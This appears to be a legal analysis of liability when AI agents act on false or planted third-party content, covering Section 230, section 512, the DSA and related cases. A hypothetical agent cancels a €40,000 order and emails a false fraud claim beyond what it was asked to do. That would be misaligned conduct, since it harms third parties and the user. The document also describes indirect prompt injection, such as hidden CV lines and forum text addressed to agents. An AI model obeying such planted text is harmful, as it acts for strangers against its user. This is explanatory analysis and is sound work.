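# Liability for AI agents that act on third-party instructions and content

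## How AI agents read, repeat and act on other people's content

An AI agent is a system that runs on a language model and takes actions through tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment method. People use agents to compare products, book travel, sort email and place orders. Strangers write much of the material an agent works from, such as web pages, reviews, messages and attached files. If that material is false or was written to mislead the software that reads it, the agent may repeat it or act on it, and someone who has never used the agent can suffer the loss. Liability law determines who must compensate that person. Lawmakers and courts developed most of the rules for online services when those services did little more than carry or store other people's content, and it is an open question how far those rules fit agents.

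Definitions of "agent" vary widely. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, loosely defines an agent as software that pursues a task for a user with the help of outside tools. The definition in *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, is broad enough to include programs that follow preset rules and contain no language model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, is stricter and includes only systems that work with little oversight, break a broad goal into steps, cope with vague instructions and change things outside the conversation. In practice, a system had to be able to make at least three tool calls without step-by-step guidance, and to write to a computer as well as read from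 it.

### One task, step by step

Most of the legal difficulty starts in the agent's working loop, which is simple. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and agents that shop or answer email use the same one.

Suppose a user asks which of several suppliers to buy from. The agent's software adds the request to a longer text, the prompt, which already contains standing instructions from the company and a list of available tools. The model receives the prompt as a series of tokens, which are numbers that stand for words or pieces of words, and produces new tokens one at a time. The software turns these back into text, which is either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call, such as opening a web page. If it is a tool call, the software carries it out, adds the result (here, the text of the page) to the prompt, and runs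 the model again on the whole prompt. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user.

So the stranger's page ends up in the same prompt as the user's request, and it stays there. The software resends the earlier messages and tool results with every new step, so a false sentence from a page the agent opened early on can still influence what it does much later. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is called the context window. When a conversation nears the limit, Codex replaces the history with a shorter version, which could well keep a claim but lose its source. Agents with a lasting memory carry the problem from one task to the next. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent may keep acting on a false premise long after the original source has disappeared.

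An agent's closing message to the user is often the least important thing it produces. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is usually the code it has changed on the user's machine. A shopping agent's main output is an order. The agent may therefore have already caused harm by the time the user reads its message.

### Why text on a web page can work as an instruction

A language model has no built-in way to separate text it should only read from instructions it should follow, a distinction people rarely get wrong. It processes all the tokens in its context window through the same mechanism, as *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) sets out, and it has learned which text to treat as instructions from position, formatting and statistical patterns. Prompts can label text to show its priority. In Codex, for example, each item has a role, and the system's instructions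 rank above the user's. But such labels are one more input to the model's prediction. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) classes them as useful engineering practice that falls short of a hard security boundary.

Older systems also mixed data with commands. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) gives the example of the old telephone network, which sent control signals along the same channel as voices, so a caller could whistle commands into the phone. AT&T eventually fixed this by redesigning the switch to put signals and voices on separate channels. Databases had a similar weakness, which attackers exploited by typing commands into web forms. Programmers can reliably prevent this by writing queries so that the database never treats a visitor's entry as a command.

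No such fix exists for language models. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this is because inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'". He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever close the gap completely.

Indirect prompt injection exploits the gap. Someone plants text in outside content, and an agent reads it as an instruction. The attacker needs no access to the agent, whereas in direct prompt injection the user types the hostile text. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve the application. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the technique to phishing, with the model in place of the email's recipient. Developers train models to resist injection,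 with partial success. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found that contestants could mislead all 13 models they tested, in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. They regard these figures as an upper bound, not a real-world frequency.

David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with wide permissions that an outsider with few permissions tricks into acting on the outsider's behalf. The comparison is also helpful to lawyers, because an email sent by a tricked agent comes from the user's account and carries the user's name, even though the idea for it came from someone the user has never heard of.

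Agents can also cause plenty of harm without a planted instruction. An agent can read a lie on an ordinary page and treat it as fact, as a hurried employee might. Better separation of instructions from data would not prevent this, because the lie is data and the agent has handled it as data. Some errors don't involve a false source at all. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) mentions a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees.

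### Browsing, relaying and acting

It helps to divide an agent's work into browsing, relaying and acting, because the law may treat them differently.

Browsing means gaining access to content by opening a page, logging in to an account or downloading a file. The site is the party most likely to complain, and the dispute is over whether the agent had permission to be there. It can arise even if nobody reads what the agent collected. Much depends on whose credentials the agent uses. Some products have a "logged out" mode, in which the agent visits sites without the user's passwords, so it can reach and leak much less.

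Relaying means summarising or repeating what the agent found. Chat products with web search mostly do this, so Staufer and colleagues distinguish them from true browser agents. Relayed text can do serious harm, for example to a reputation, but only if someone reads it. Riedl and Desai describe the dangers of text-only systems as "blunted" by their passivity, since a person still has to interpret the output and act on it.

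Acting means changing something outside the conversation, as when an agent buys, cancels, sends or deletes. An agent can do this without a person taking part. Staufer and colleagues rate browser agents as riskier than search tools because they can run in the background, start work when an event triggers them and complete transactions directly. The usual safeguard is a confirmation step, where the agent must ask the user before continuing. OpenAI often requires one before an agent sends an email or completes a purchase.

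Reading, repeating and acting can overlap. Riedl and Desai cite an airline chatbot that authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. The chatbot only produced words, but a customer could take them as a commitment by the company. Sending an email to an outsider is an action that also repeats whatever the email contains.

### The people and companies involved

The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the company that offers the agent to users. They can be the same company but often are not, since nearly all of the 30 products in the index by Staufer and colleagues depend on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini). A deployer that did not train the model still has a great deal of control, because it picks the agent's tools and writes standing instructions that users never see. *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, in The Regulatory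 Review, gives the example of a shopping agent that favours retailers who share revenue with the company behind it.

The user is the person or business the agent works for. The source is whoever wrote or hosts the outside content that the agent reads, so a single forum post may have two sources, its author and the forum's operator. An affected person is anyone, other than the agent's user or maker, who is harmed by what the agent says or does. Riedl and Desai say that computer scientists have given affected people too little thought, and that their standard picture of an agent includes the person who instructs it but leaves out the other party to a transaction.

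Affected persons also start in the weakest legal position, because they have no contract with the deployer or the developer and must rely on the general law. A user has a contract with the deployer, and the deployer usually has one with the developer. Those contracts can settle in advance who bears which loss.

The agent itself is not on the list. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a long legal statement on harms from AI. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* describes the taskforce as an industry-led initiative to promote the use of English law. According to a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, the statement's analysis is that an AI tool is not a person. Any compensation would therefore have to come from one of the people or companies around the agent.

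### The flour mill

In a hypothetical case, a bakery owner asks an agent to review the bakery's suppliers. The agent reads a forum post whose author falsely claims that a court convicted one of the suppliers, a flour mill, of fraud. The agent repeats the claim in its report to the owner, cancels a €40,000 order with the mill and emails the claim to two other bakeries. The mill finds out and complains to the deployer.

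In a second version the post also contains text addressed to AI agents, telling them to send those emails. Everything else is the same.

The agent is browsing when it opens the forum, relaying when it reports to the owner, and acting when it cancels the order. Sending the emails is both relaying and acting. The mill is the obvious affected person, but the two other bakeries may also be affected if they drop a sound supplier because of a false email. The owner has been harmed too, having lost a supplier through the agent's mistake, but may also face a claim from the mill over the cancelled order.

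The owner asked for a review of suppliers, and nobody asked for the cancellation or the emails. A review arguably includes dropping a fraudulent supplier, but the request is much harder to read as covering the emails. A confirmation step would probably have stopped the emails. It might not have saved the order, because the owner would have relied on the same false report.

In the first version, the post's author may have been writing only for human readers and may even have believed the story. In the second, the author planted text to make other people's agents spread it, which makes the author far more blameworthy and raises the question of whether the developer and deployer guarded against a known kind of attack. But the planted text accounts only for the emails. In both versions, the cancellation happens because the agent took a stranger's word for a criminal conviction, and the mill's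 loss is the same.

### Fault, strict liability and the protections from both

Lawyers disagree about whether existing rules can cope with cases like the mill's. Mills & Reeve report in *FutureProof* (2026) that the UK taskforce, overall, considers established principles of English law sufficient. The Regulatory Review argues the opposite about tort law, the law of civil wrongs, because courts traditionally look for a clear link between what a human intended and the harm that followed, and an agent can produce results that no individual programmed or anticipated.

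Fault means intention or negligence, and negligence means a failure to take reasonable care. Strict liability is liability without fault. Wagner (2012) explains in *Strict Liability* that when a loss occurs even though the defendant took due care, the victim bears it under a fault rule, while the person responsible for the danger bears it under strict liability. Under a fault rule, the mill would therefore have to find something that the deployer or developer did carelessly, such as testing the agent poorly or letting it cancel large orders unasked. Wagner adds that the two rules differ less in court than in theory, because reasonable care demands more precautions when an activity is more dangerous.

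Strict liability is probably not the mill's best hope in English law. According to Slaughter and May's summary of the taskforce's statement, strict liability for defective products covers only death, personal injury and damage to private property, whereas the mill has lost an order and some of its reputation.

Secondary liability is liability for helping or enabling someone else's wrong. If the author of the post has defamed the mill, the mill might argue that the deployer helped to spread the defamation, which is a different claim from carelessness by the deployer itself. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) also uses the term for vicarious liability, under which an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs at work even if the employer did nothing wrong.

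An immunity bars a claim regardless of what the company knew. If the deployer had one, the mill would lose even if the deployer had read the complaint, believed it and done nothing. A safe harbour protects a company only while it meets stated conditions, such as removing material promptly after a complaint. The best-known examples come from American copyright law. *What Is a Safe Harbor?*, by Winston & Strawn, lists four, for services that transmit material, cache it, store it at a user's direction or help people find it, and cancelling an order with a flour mill is none of these.

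## Immunity for content supplied by others

American law gives online services their broadest protection through the immunity in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. The core of Section 230 is one sentence, subsection (c)(1), which bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider".

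Congress wrote that sentence in response to a 1995 New York case, *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy*. Prodigy ran message boards that received over 60,000 posts a day, and it deleted some of them for bad taste. The court concluded that this made Prodigy a publisher, like a newspaper, and therefore responsible for a defamatory post it had missed. CompuServe had won a similar case because it had no chance to review the material, so companies were safest if they didn't review posts at all. In *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, said Congress wanted to protect companies that remove users' content, but not companies that create content. Most of the argument about AI is over whether generated text counts as users' content or as content the company creates.

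### What a company has to show

An agent running in a company's data centre easily fits the definition of a provider in *47 USCS § 230*, which covers any service, system or "access software provider" that gives multiple users access to a server. *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines access software to include tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or that search, forward or translate it, which fairly describes an agent that reads the web. Qualifying as a provider only allows a company to raise the defence, and it can still lose if the harmful words were its own.

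The section also protects a "user", and EFF, a digital rights group, points out that this includes ordinary people who forward other people's emails. Someone whose agent forwards a stranger's accusation may therefore have a defence separate from the deployer's.

Immunity also requires that the claim treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker. Courts decide this by examining the underlying duty, whatever the claim is called. The Ninth Circuit in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) repeated its test that Section 230(c)(1) bars a claim if the duty would oblige the company to monitor third-party content. Defamation is the standard example, since a company could avoid liability only by checking what other people had written.

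AI companies have the most trouble meeting the requirement that the information come from "another" provider. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Because of the words "in part", a piece of text can have two providers, and a company that is one of them has no immunity for it. Courts apply this to each piece of content separately, so a company can have immunity for only some of the sentences on a page.

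### Roommates.com and the material contribution test

Roommates.com matched people who had spare rooms with people looking for a room. To join, subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, and to choose their preferences on the same points from menus. Fair housing groups sued for discrimination, and the company said that its subscribers had supplied the information.

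The judges had to decide what it means to "develop" information. The majority held that a company develops unlawful content if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality", which lawyers call the material contribution test. This was a middle course between two other readings. The broadest reading would cover almost every website, including a search engine that puts results in order, and would leave nothing of the immunity. Limiting the word to content that originates entirely with the website would ignore the words "in part".

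Under that test, the company had no immunity for its compulsory questions, for the profiles it built from the answers, or for a search system that hid listings based on the same criteria. It kept its immunity for an open "Additional Comments" box, where some subscribers wrote plainly discriminatory demands, because it published the comments as written and had not asked for discriminatory content.

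Several of the majority's examples are useful for AI. A search engine that answers a query for a "white roommate" is a neutral tool, and its operator is not a developer of the content. An editor who corrects spelling or trims for length keeps the immunity, but loses it by removing the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a painting, because that edit makes the message defamatory. Three judges dissented in part, warning that the majority had exposed ordinary sorting and searching to lawsuits.

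The majority also explained an earlier case, *Batzel v. Smith* (2003), in which the editor of an email newsletter circulated a tip that some artwork was stolen. The editor's immunity depended on whether the tipster had offered the message for publication. If the tipster had not, the decision to publish was the editor's own. This could matter a good deal for agents, which collect material that nobody has submitted to them.

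### Why a complaint does not end the immunity

In April 1995 someone posted an advertisement on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing, and listed the home telephone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with it. Within days Zeran was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained repeatedly to AOL, which promised to remove the post but refused to publish a retraction, and more posts appeared.

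In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Zeran argued that Section 230 protected AOL only as a publisher, and that AOL was also a distributor, like a bookseller, who becomes liable on learning that a book is defamatory. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument. It reasoned that defamation law treats a distributor as one kind of publisher, and that a company responding to a complaint is acting as a publisher when it decides whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post.

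The judges also thought that liability after notice would work badly. A service would have to investigate every complaint quickly and make a legal judgement on it. Because it could be liable for keeping a post but not for deleting one, it would delete lawful posts too. Looking for bad material would only make it aware of more posts it could be liable for, and anyone who disliked a post could create the basis for a lawsuit just by complaining.

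The argument from volume also applies to AI agents, which produce far more text than any staff could check. The argument about deletion applies less well, because when an agent has sent a false email to two people, the remedy is usually a second email, which removes nobody's lawful speech. But Zeran had also complained about the missing retraction, and that complaint failed, so a company has no legal duty to correct anything the immunity covers.

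### Advertising tools that write the advertisement

The closest rulings on generative AI concern Meta's advertising tools. In *Forrest v. Meta*, the Australian billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over Facebook advertisements that used his name and likeness to promote fraudulent investments. Forrest alleged that scammers supplied only basic material, and that Meta's software determined how the finished advertisements looked, partly by mixing images and text and partly with generative AI. Meta disputed this, but a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case at the outset must accept the plaintiff's version of the facts, so in June 2024 the judge let the case continue. The ruling left open whether the tools were neutral or had contributed to what made the advertisements illegal.

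The law professor Eric Goldman thinks the judge was too generous. In *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, he compares the case to *Goddard v. Google*, where Google kept its immunity even though it allegedly made suggestions about other people's scam advertisements. He adds that courts have relied on the phrase "neutral tools" since *Roommates.com* without defining it.

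*Bouck v. Meta*, decided on 24 March 2026, went further. The plaintiffs had clicked on advertisements for investment groups, joined WhatsApp chats and bought shares in a Chinese company that became nearly worthless. They blamed three Meta tools: Flexible Format, which chose images and layout; Dynamic Creative, which recombined material from the advertiser; and Advantage+ Creative, which generated new text and images. According to the complaint, the scammers used the tools to run at least 86 variations of advertisements featuring one well-known Wall Street analyst.

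*No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes the ruling at length. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg relied on an experiment by a Reuters journalist, who told Meta's Advantage+ Creative to ask readers whether they were interested in returns of 10% a week. The tool produced that question and added unrequested lines, including a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the tool would have written nothing without the scammers' ideas, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". As Tushnet (2026) explains in *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, the judge distinguished arranging information that users provide, which the immunity allows, from creating it. The evidence would have to establish whether Meta's tools had written the false statements in these advertisements.

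On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a similar case in the Northern District of California, *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Scammers had made their own advertisements impersonating financial professionals, and the professionals complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements. Seeborg treated the algorithms' role as help with distribution, which Section 230 covers. Courts elsewhere may deny immunity even for distribution. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) notes that the Third Circuit denied immunity for TikTok's recommendations in 2024.

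Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* on 11 June 2026, before considering any evidence, under a federal statute that bars certain state-law suits over securities fraud, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. The plaintiffs had got past Section 230 by arguing that Meta itself made false statements, but that argument turned their case into a securities case. The best-known ruling against immunity for generated text therefore comes from one trial judge, who assumed that the allegations were true. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers writing for the firm Katten, say its practical importance depends on whether other courts follow it.

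### Quoting, paraphrasing, inventing and acting

A deployer has the strongest claim to immunity when its agent quotes a web page word for word and cites the source. The quotation resembles what users wrote in the comments box in Roommates.com. Although the agent chose the page, search engines also choose which pages to show.

A paraphrase is harder because the cases can be read in two ways, with different results. Under the material contribution test, a faithful paraphrase of a lie adds nothing to what makes it unlawful, so the deployer should win. But Goldman suggests that *Bouck* may draw the line at new wording, which would leave only verbatim copying clearly protected. The facts of *Bouck* do not require that reading, since the Reuters journalist's tool had added false promises that went beyond the request. Crowell & Moring expect courts to treat AI summaries as an issue of first impression.

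If the agent invents a claim, no other provider supplied it, so the defence should fail. It should also fail if the agent's summary turns an acquittal into a conviction. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’*, cites the Fourth Circuit's decision in *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*. In that case, Section 230 did not bar claims that a company had introduced errors while processing public records, even though the records came from others.

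Some people, including the law professor Eugene Volokh, would deny protection to generated text altogether. Written testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee likewise opposed any immunity for harms caused by a generative system's "own outputs". On this view, the words are the company's because it built the system that generated them.

Defenders of immunity argue first that a model writes only what a user asks for, so the user is the real author. Meta argued something close to this in *Bouck* and lost, although the scammers had asked for fraudulent advertisements and got them. The argument is weaker still for an agent, whose user may have asked only for a list of suppliers. Their second argument, that the content came from other sources, is better. An agent that reports a false claim from a forum got the claim from someone else, and Congress expressly included software that digests content.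 Villanueva accepts that a chatbot's operator could call it a neutral tool when it merely presents other people's reporting. The argument is weaker when the chatbot supplies its own conclusion for users to rely on.

Courts can decide claims about an agent's actions without resolving that dispute. Cancelling an order or deleting a file is hard to describe as publishing. A claim over a cancelled order rests on a duty not to interfere with other people's contracts, or to take care before ending one, and the same duty would apply if a software bug had cancelled the order. The deployer could have required a confirmation step, which involves no monitoring of third-party content. That answers a possible defense that it could have prevented the harm only by checking the web page. When the Fourth Circuit counted withdrawing content among a publisher's functions, it meant decisions about what a service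 shows its readers. Deleting a customer's invoices is a different kind of act, though a deployer might cite the ruling in its defense.

Congress could settle whether the immunity covers generated text by amending the statute, and some members have proposed to. The Free Speech Coalition's *Deepfake Liability Act* page describes a House bill that would exclude AI-generated content from the immunity. The trade group's *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* page describes another, which would repeal Section 230 entirely on 31 December 2026. As of July 2026, the group had recorded no action on either bill since its introduction in December 2025. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a draft Senate bill that would repeal the section two years after enactment. On 18 March 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on possible changes,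 according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Revisits Liability Law as Tech Industry Battles in Court* (2026). The only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list updated on 3 August, is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025.

### A defence to liability, but no shield from suit

The Ninth Circuit's 2026 decision in *California v. Meta* arose from thousands of lawsuits accusing Meta of designing addictive platforms. A trial judge refused to dismiss some of the claims, and Meta appealed immediately. Federal courts normally hear appeals only when a case is over, but they make an exception for rights that a trial itself would destroy, such as some government officials' immunity from being sued.

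On 10 August 2026 a three-judge panel held that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit. A company that fails to get a case dismissed must therefore usually wait for final judgment before it can appeal. Meta had relied on the phrase "No cause of action may be brought" elsewhere in the section. The judges read this phrase as overriding inconsistent state law, and noted that Congress has explicitly granted immunity from suit in other statutes. The Tenth Circuit reached the same result in 2016.

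A company can still ask for early dismissal, as Meta did successfully in *Suddeth*, but it no longer has an automatic right to appeal immediately if the court refuses. Critics regard that as a heavy loss. In Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), Mike Masnick argues that the whole value of Section 230 is in ending bad cases as early as possible, because many websites would rather remove lawful content than pay for years of litigation. EFF worries most about small services. Both he and EFF cite Roommates.com, and EFF quotes its line about protecting websites from "having to fight costly and protracted legal battles", which the panel did not address. EPIC, a privacy group that had filed a brief supporting the plaintiffs, takes their side in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026).

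The panel's reading of the text is persuasive, but the critics are right about the cost, which will probably affect AI companies more than most. Whether a person or a program wrote a sentence is a question of fact, and a judge can seldom answer it before seeing evidence. Companies also need to keep that evidence. Also on 10 August 2026, the judge in *Forrest* penalised Meta for failing to preserve data on how its tools had altered the advertisements. Where delivery records are incomplete, the court will presume that Meta used every optimisation its tools created for an advertisement. A deployer without a record of what its agent read and wrote could face a similar penalty.

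### Applying the immunity to the flour mill

Section 230 matters to the mill only if it sues in an American court. The mill's being European makes no difference there, since the judge in *Forrest* applied the section to an Australian's claim. The forum's operator would have an ordinary Section 230 defence, but the author of the post would not.

Whether the deployer is immune for the agent's report to the bakery owner depends on the report's wording. If the agent quoted the post and linked to it, the deployer should win. If the agent wrote flatly that a court had convicted the mill of fraud, the deployer can still argue that the accusation came from the post's author. The mill would answer that the agent contributed to the harm by turning an anonymous rumour into a finding, and either side could win.

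The emails to the two bakeries raise both the same issue and the one from *Batzel*. Someone who writes an ordinary forum post offers it to the forum's readers and doesn't ask the deployer to email it to anyone, but someone who plants instructions for the agent does ask for that. The deployer therefore has a somewhat better claim to immunity when an attacker has hijacked its agent than when the agent sends the emails unprompted, which is an odd result for a rule meant to encourage companies to screen out bad material. The bakery owner, as a "user", could try the same defence.

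Where the immunity applies, the deployer may let both bakeries go on believing the story. The immunity almost certainly doesn't cover the cancelled €40,000 order, so the mill would do best to base its case on that loss. But California law generally doesn't allow compensation for negligence that causes only financial loss. Seeborg let the investors in *Bouck* proceed despite that rule, and The Volokh Conspiracy doubted that he was right to.

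## Safe harbours that depend on removing content after notice

Section 230 does not affect intellectual property law, so it did not protect online services from copyright claims over what their users posted. In 1998 Congress added a safe harbour for those claims in section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* describes this as a "grand bargain" between the creative industries and internet companies. The European Union has a similar system for illegal content of all kinds, and the United States now has a separate one for intimate images.

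The flour mill could not use section 512 because nobody has copied its work. The section is still useful here because it sets out a complete takedown procedure, including what happens when the complaint is wrong.

### Section 512, from notice to restoration

Section 512 of *Title 17—Copyrights* protects the four functions listed earlier: transmission, caching (keeping a temporary copy to serve later requests), storage and search. Each function has its own conditions, so a company can qualify for protection for one function but not another. For all four, the company must have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances and tell its users about it. It must also accommodate the standard technical measures that copyright owners use to identify or protect their works, but it has no duty to monitor its service.

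The full takedown procedure applies to storage. Suppose a photographer finds one of her pictures on a hosting site. The site must already have given the Copyright Office the name of a contact person for complaints. In her notice to that person, she must sign, give her contact details, identify the picture, and include enough information to find the copy. She must also state that the notice is accurate and that she believes in good faith that the use is unauthorised. She risks a penalty for perjury only if she falsely claims that she may act for the copyright owner.

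If a copyright owner's notice is seriously incomplete, it doesn't count as evidence that the site knew about the infringement. But if the notice identifies the work, locates the copy and says how to reach the owner, this rule applies only if the site contacts her or takes other reasonable steps to help her complete it.

After a valid notice, the site must remove the picture "expeditiously", which section 512 does not define in hours or days. It must also promptly tell the user who posted it. That user can send a counter-notice, which must declare under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The site forwards the counter-notice to the photographer and must restore the picture 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless it first hears that she has sued. Lawful material can therefore stay offline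 for at least two weeks after the user objects.

A site that follows these steps in good faith is not liable to the user for the removal. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents an important fact in a notice or counter-notice must pay for the resulting damage. If the site ignores the notice, it loses its protection but may still win the case, because the photographer has to prove infringement. The protection is mainly against having to pay money, so a court can still order the site to block the picture or close an account.

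### The Digital Services Act

The EU's counterpart is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA. It keeps the main ideas of the 2000 e-Commerce Directive, as Keller and Barata note in *Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The DSA covers anything illegal under EU or national law, including defamation, so the mill could use it against the forum.

Article 4 protects a conduit, meaning a company that carries information without starting the transmission, choosing its recipients, or selecting or changing its contents. Article 5 protects automatic, temporary copies that a company makes only to pass information on more efficiently. The company must leave the copies unaltered and delete them promptly once it knows that the original has gone or that an authority has ordered its removal. Article 6 protects hosting, which means storing information that a user provides, at that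 user's request. Once the host knows of illegal content or, where someone claims damages, is aware of facts that make the illegality apparent, it must act promptly to stay protected. Article 8 bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor.

Article 16 requires every host to accept complaints electronically. A notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact location, such as a web address, and include the sender's name, email address and a statement of good faith. The notice gives the host knowledge of the illegal content only if a careful company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The mill's notice would therefore be stronger with an official record showing that it has no conviction, because a denial alone would leave the forum with competing accounts from two strangers.

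The host must decide promptly and carefully, tell the mill the result, and give the post's author reasons for any removal. The DSA has no equivalent of the American timetable for putting material back. Instead, online platforms, except small ones, must run an internal complaints system. They must also suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. The DSA has no separate safe harbour for search tools, so a search engine is protected only if its activity counts as conduit, caching or hosting.

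### Forty-eight hours for intimate images

The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) goes further than section 512 by creating a duty to remove content after notice. A platform that does not reasonably comply violates a federal trade rule, which the Federal Trade Commission enforces. According to the National Law Review, the platform duties took effect on 19 May 2026.

A person who appears in an intimate image published without consent can send the platform a signed request that identifies the image. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. It must also make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". The Act gives the person who posted the image no right to send a counter-notice, and it protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith. A platform that is unsure whether an image is lawful therefore has good reason to remove it.

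The Act covers AI-made images by defining a "digital forgery" as an intimate depiction of an identifiable person, made or altered by software, that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. The removal provisions don't use that term, but they apply to intimate depictions generally, which by definition include forgeries. Since May 2026, someone whose face appears in a convincing fake has therefore had the same right to removal within 48 hours as someone in a real photograph.

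The right to have an image removed works against the site where the image appears, but much less well against the system that made it. A "covered platform" is mainly one that serves the public and primarily offers a forum for user-generated content. An image generator that delivers its pictures privately to one customer probably isn't one, unless it regularly makes non-consensual intimate images available as part of its business. If the generator then produces a slightly different forgery, the victim has to send another request, because the new image is not an identical copy.

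### Four assumptions behind takedown

All these systems assume that the complainant can identify an item, that it stays at the same address, that the company receiving the notice controls it, and that removing it ends the harm. A photograph on a hosting site normally meets all four conditions. The table applies them to what an agent reads, writes and does, in a case where the mill complains to the agent's deployer.

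| Item | Can the mill identify it? | Stable address? | Does the deployer control it? | Does removal end the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page the agent fetched | Yes | Usually | No, the forum does | Only for future readers |
| Freshly generated answer | Only if someone shows it to the mill | No | Yes | No, the agent can write it again |
| Agent's saved memory | Rarely | Yes, until the agent rewrites it | Usually | Largely, for future tasks |
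| Sent email | Yes, if a recipient shares it | Only in private mailboxes | No | No |
| Completed cancellation | Yes | It has none | No | No |

The forum post is the easy case for removal after notice, provided that the mill complains to the forum. The deployer can stop its agents from opening the page but can't take it down. Even with the page's address, a forum operator might find nothing wrong, because a website can show one text to people and another to software.

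When the accusation appears in a generated answer, the mill may have only a screenshot of someone's private chat. The deployer can delete the chat, but the next user who asks about flour suppliers may get the same accusation in different words. A takedown system deals with one item and perhaps its exact copies, but the mill needs the deployer to prevent the accusation in any wording, including in future answers.

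Saved memory is the closest thing to a hosted file. If the agent has noted that the mill has a fraud conviction, the deployer can delete the note and prevent further harm. But the mill can't see the note, so it can't give the exact location that Article 16 calls for. The deployer can't always find the note by searching for the forum's address either, because an agent that shortens its own notes may have dropped the source.

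Each of the two bakeries has its own copy of the email, usually on a mail system that the deployer doesn't run. Deleting the copies wouldn't change the mind of someone who had already read one. The TAKE IT DOWN Act excludes email from its removal duty.

The cancelled order fits these safe harbours worst. Section 512 refers to infringing "activity" as well as material, but the only responses it requires are removing material and blocking access to it. If the deployer deleted the cancellation message from the agent's records, the order would stay cancelled and the mill would lose some of its evidence.

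### Russmedia and the limits of prompt removal

Removing content promptly from an ordinary website can also fail to end the harm. On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace, falsely presenting a woman as offering sexual services. It included her photographs and telephone number. The site's owner, Russmedia Digital, took it down within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it and kept it up. A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. An appeal court reversed the award because it regarded Russmedia as a mere host, and a higher court then asked the EU's Court of Justice for guidance.

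On 2 December 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that the marketplace was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, according to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025). Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller is the party responsible for how people's data are used. The Court reasoned that although a user had written the advertisement, it reached the public only because of the marketplace.

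Such a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before it publishes them. It must then check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. If neither is the case, it must refuse publication unless another GDPR exception applies. It must also take security measures against unlawful copying. The hosting exemption does not relieve it of these duties. The case concerned the e-Commerce Directive, but the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that the same rules are now in Articles 4 to 6 and 8 of the DSA.

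Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) argues that it significantly weakens the safe harbour, but that the extent depends on how broadly courts read it. A LexBlog commentary warns against overstating the ruling's effect, stressing that the Court was dealing with a controller of sensitive data. On Taylor Wessing's wider reading, a platform with enough control could be a controller of any personal data in users' posts.

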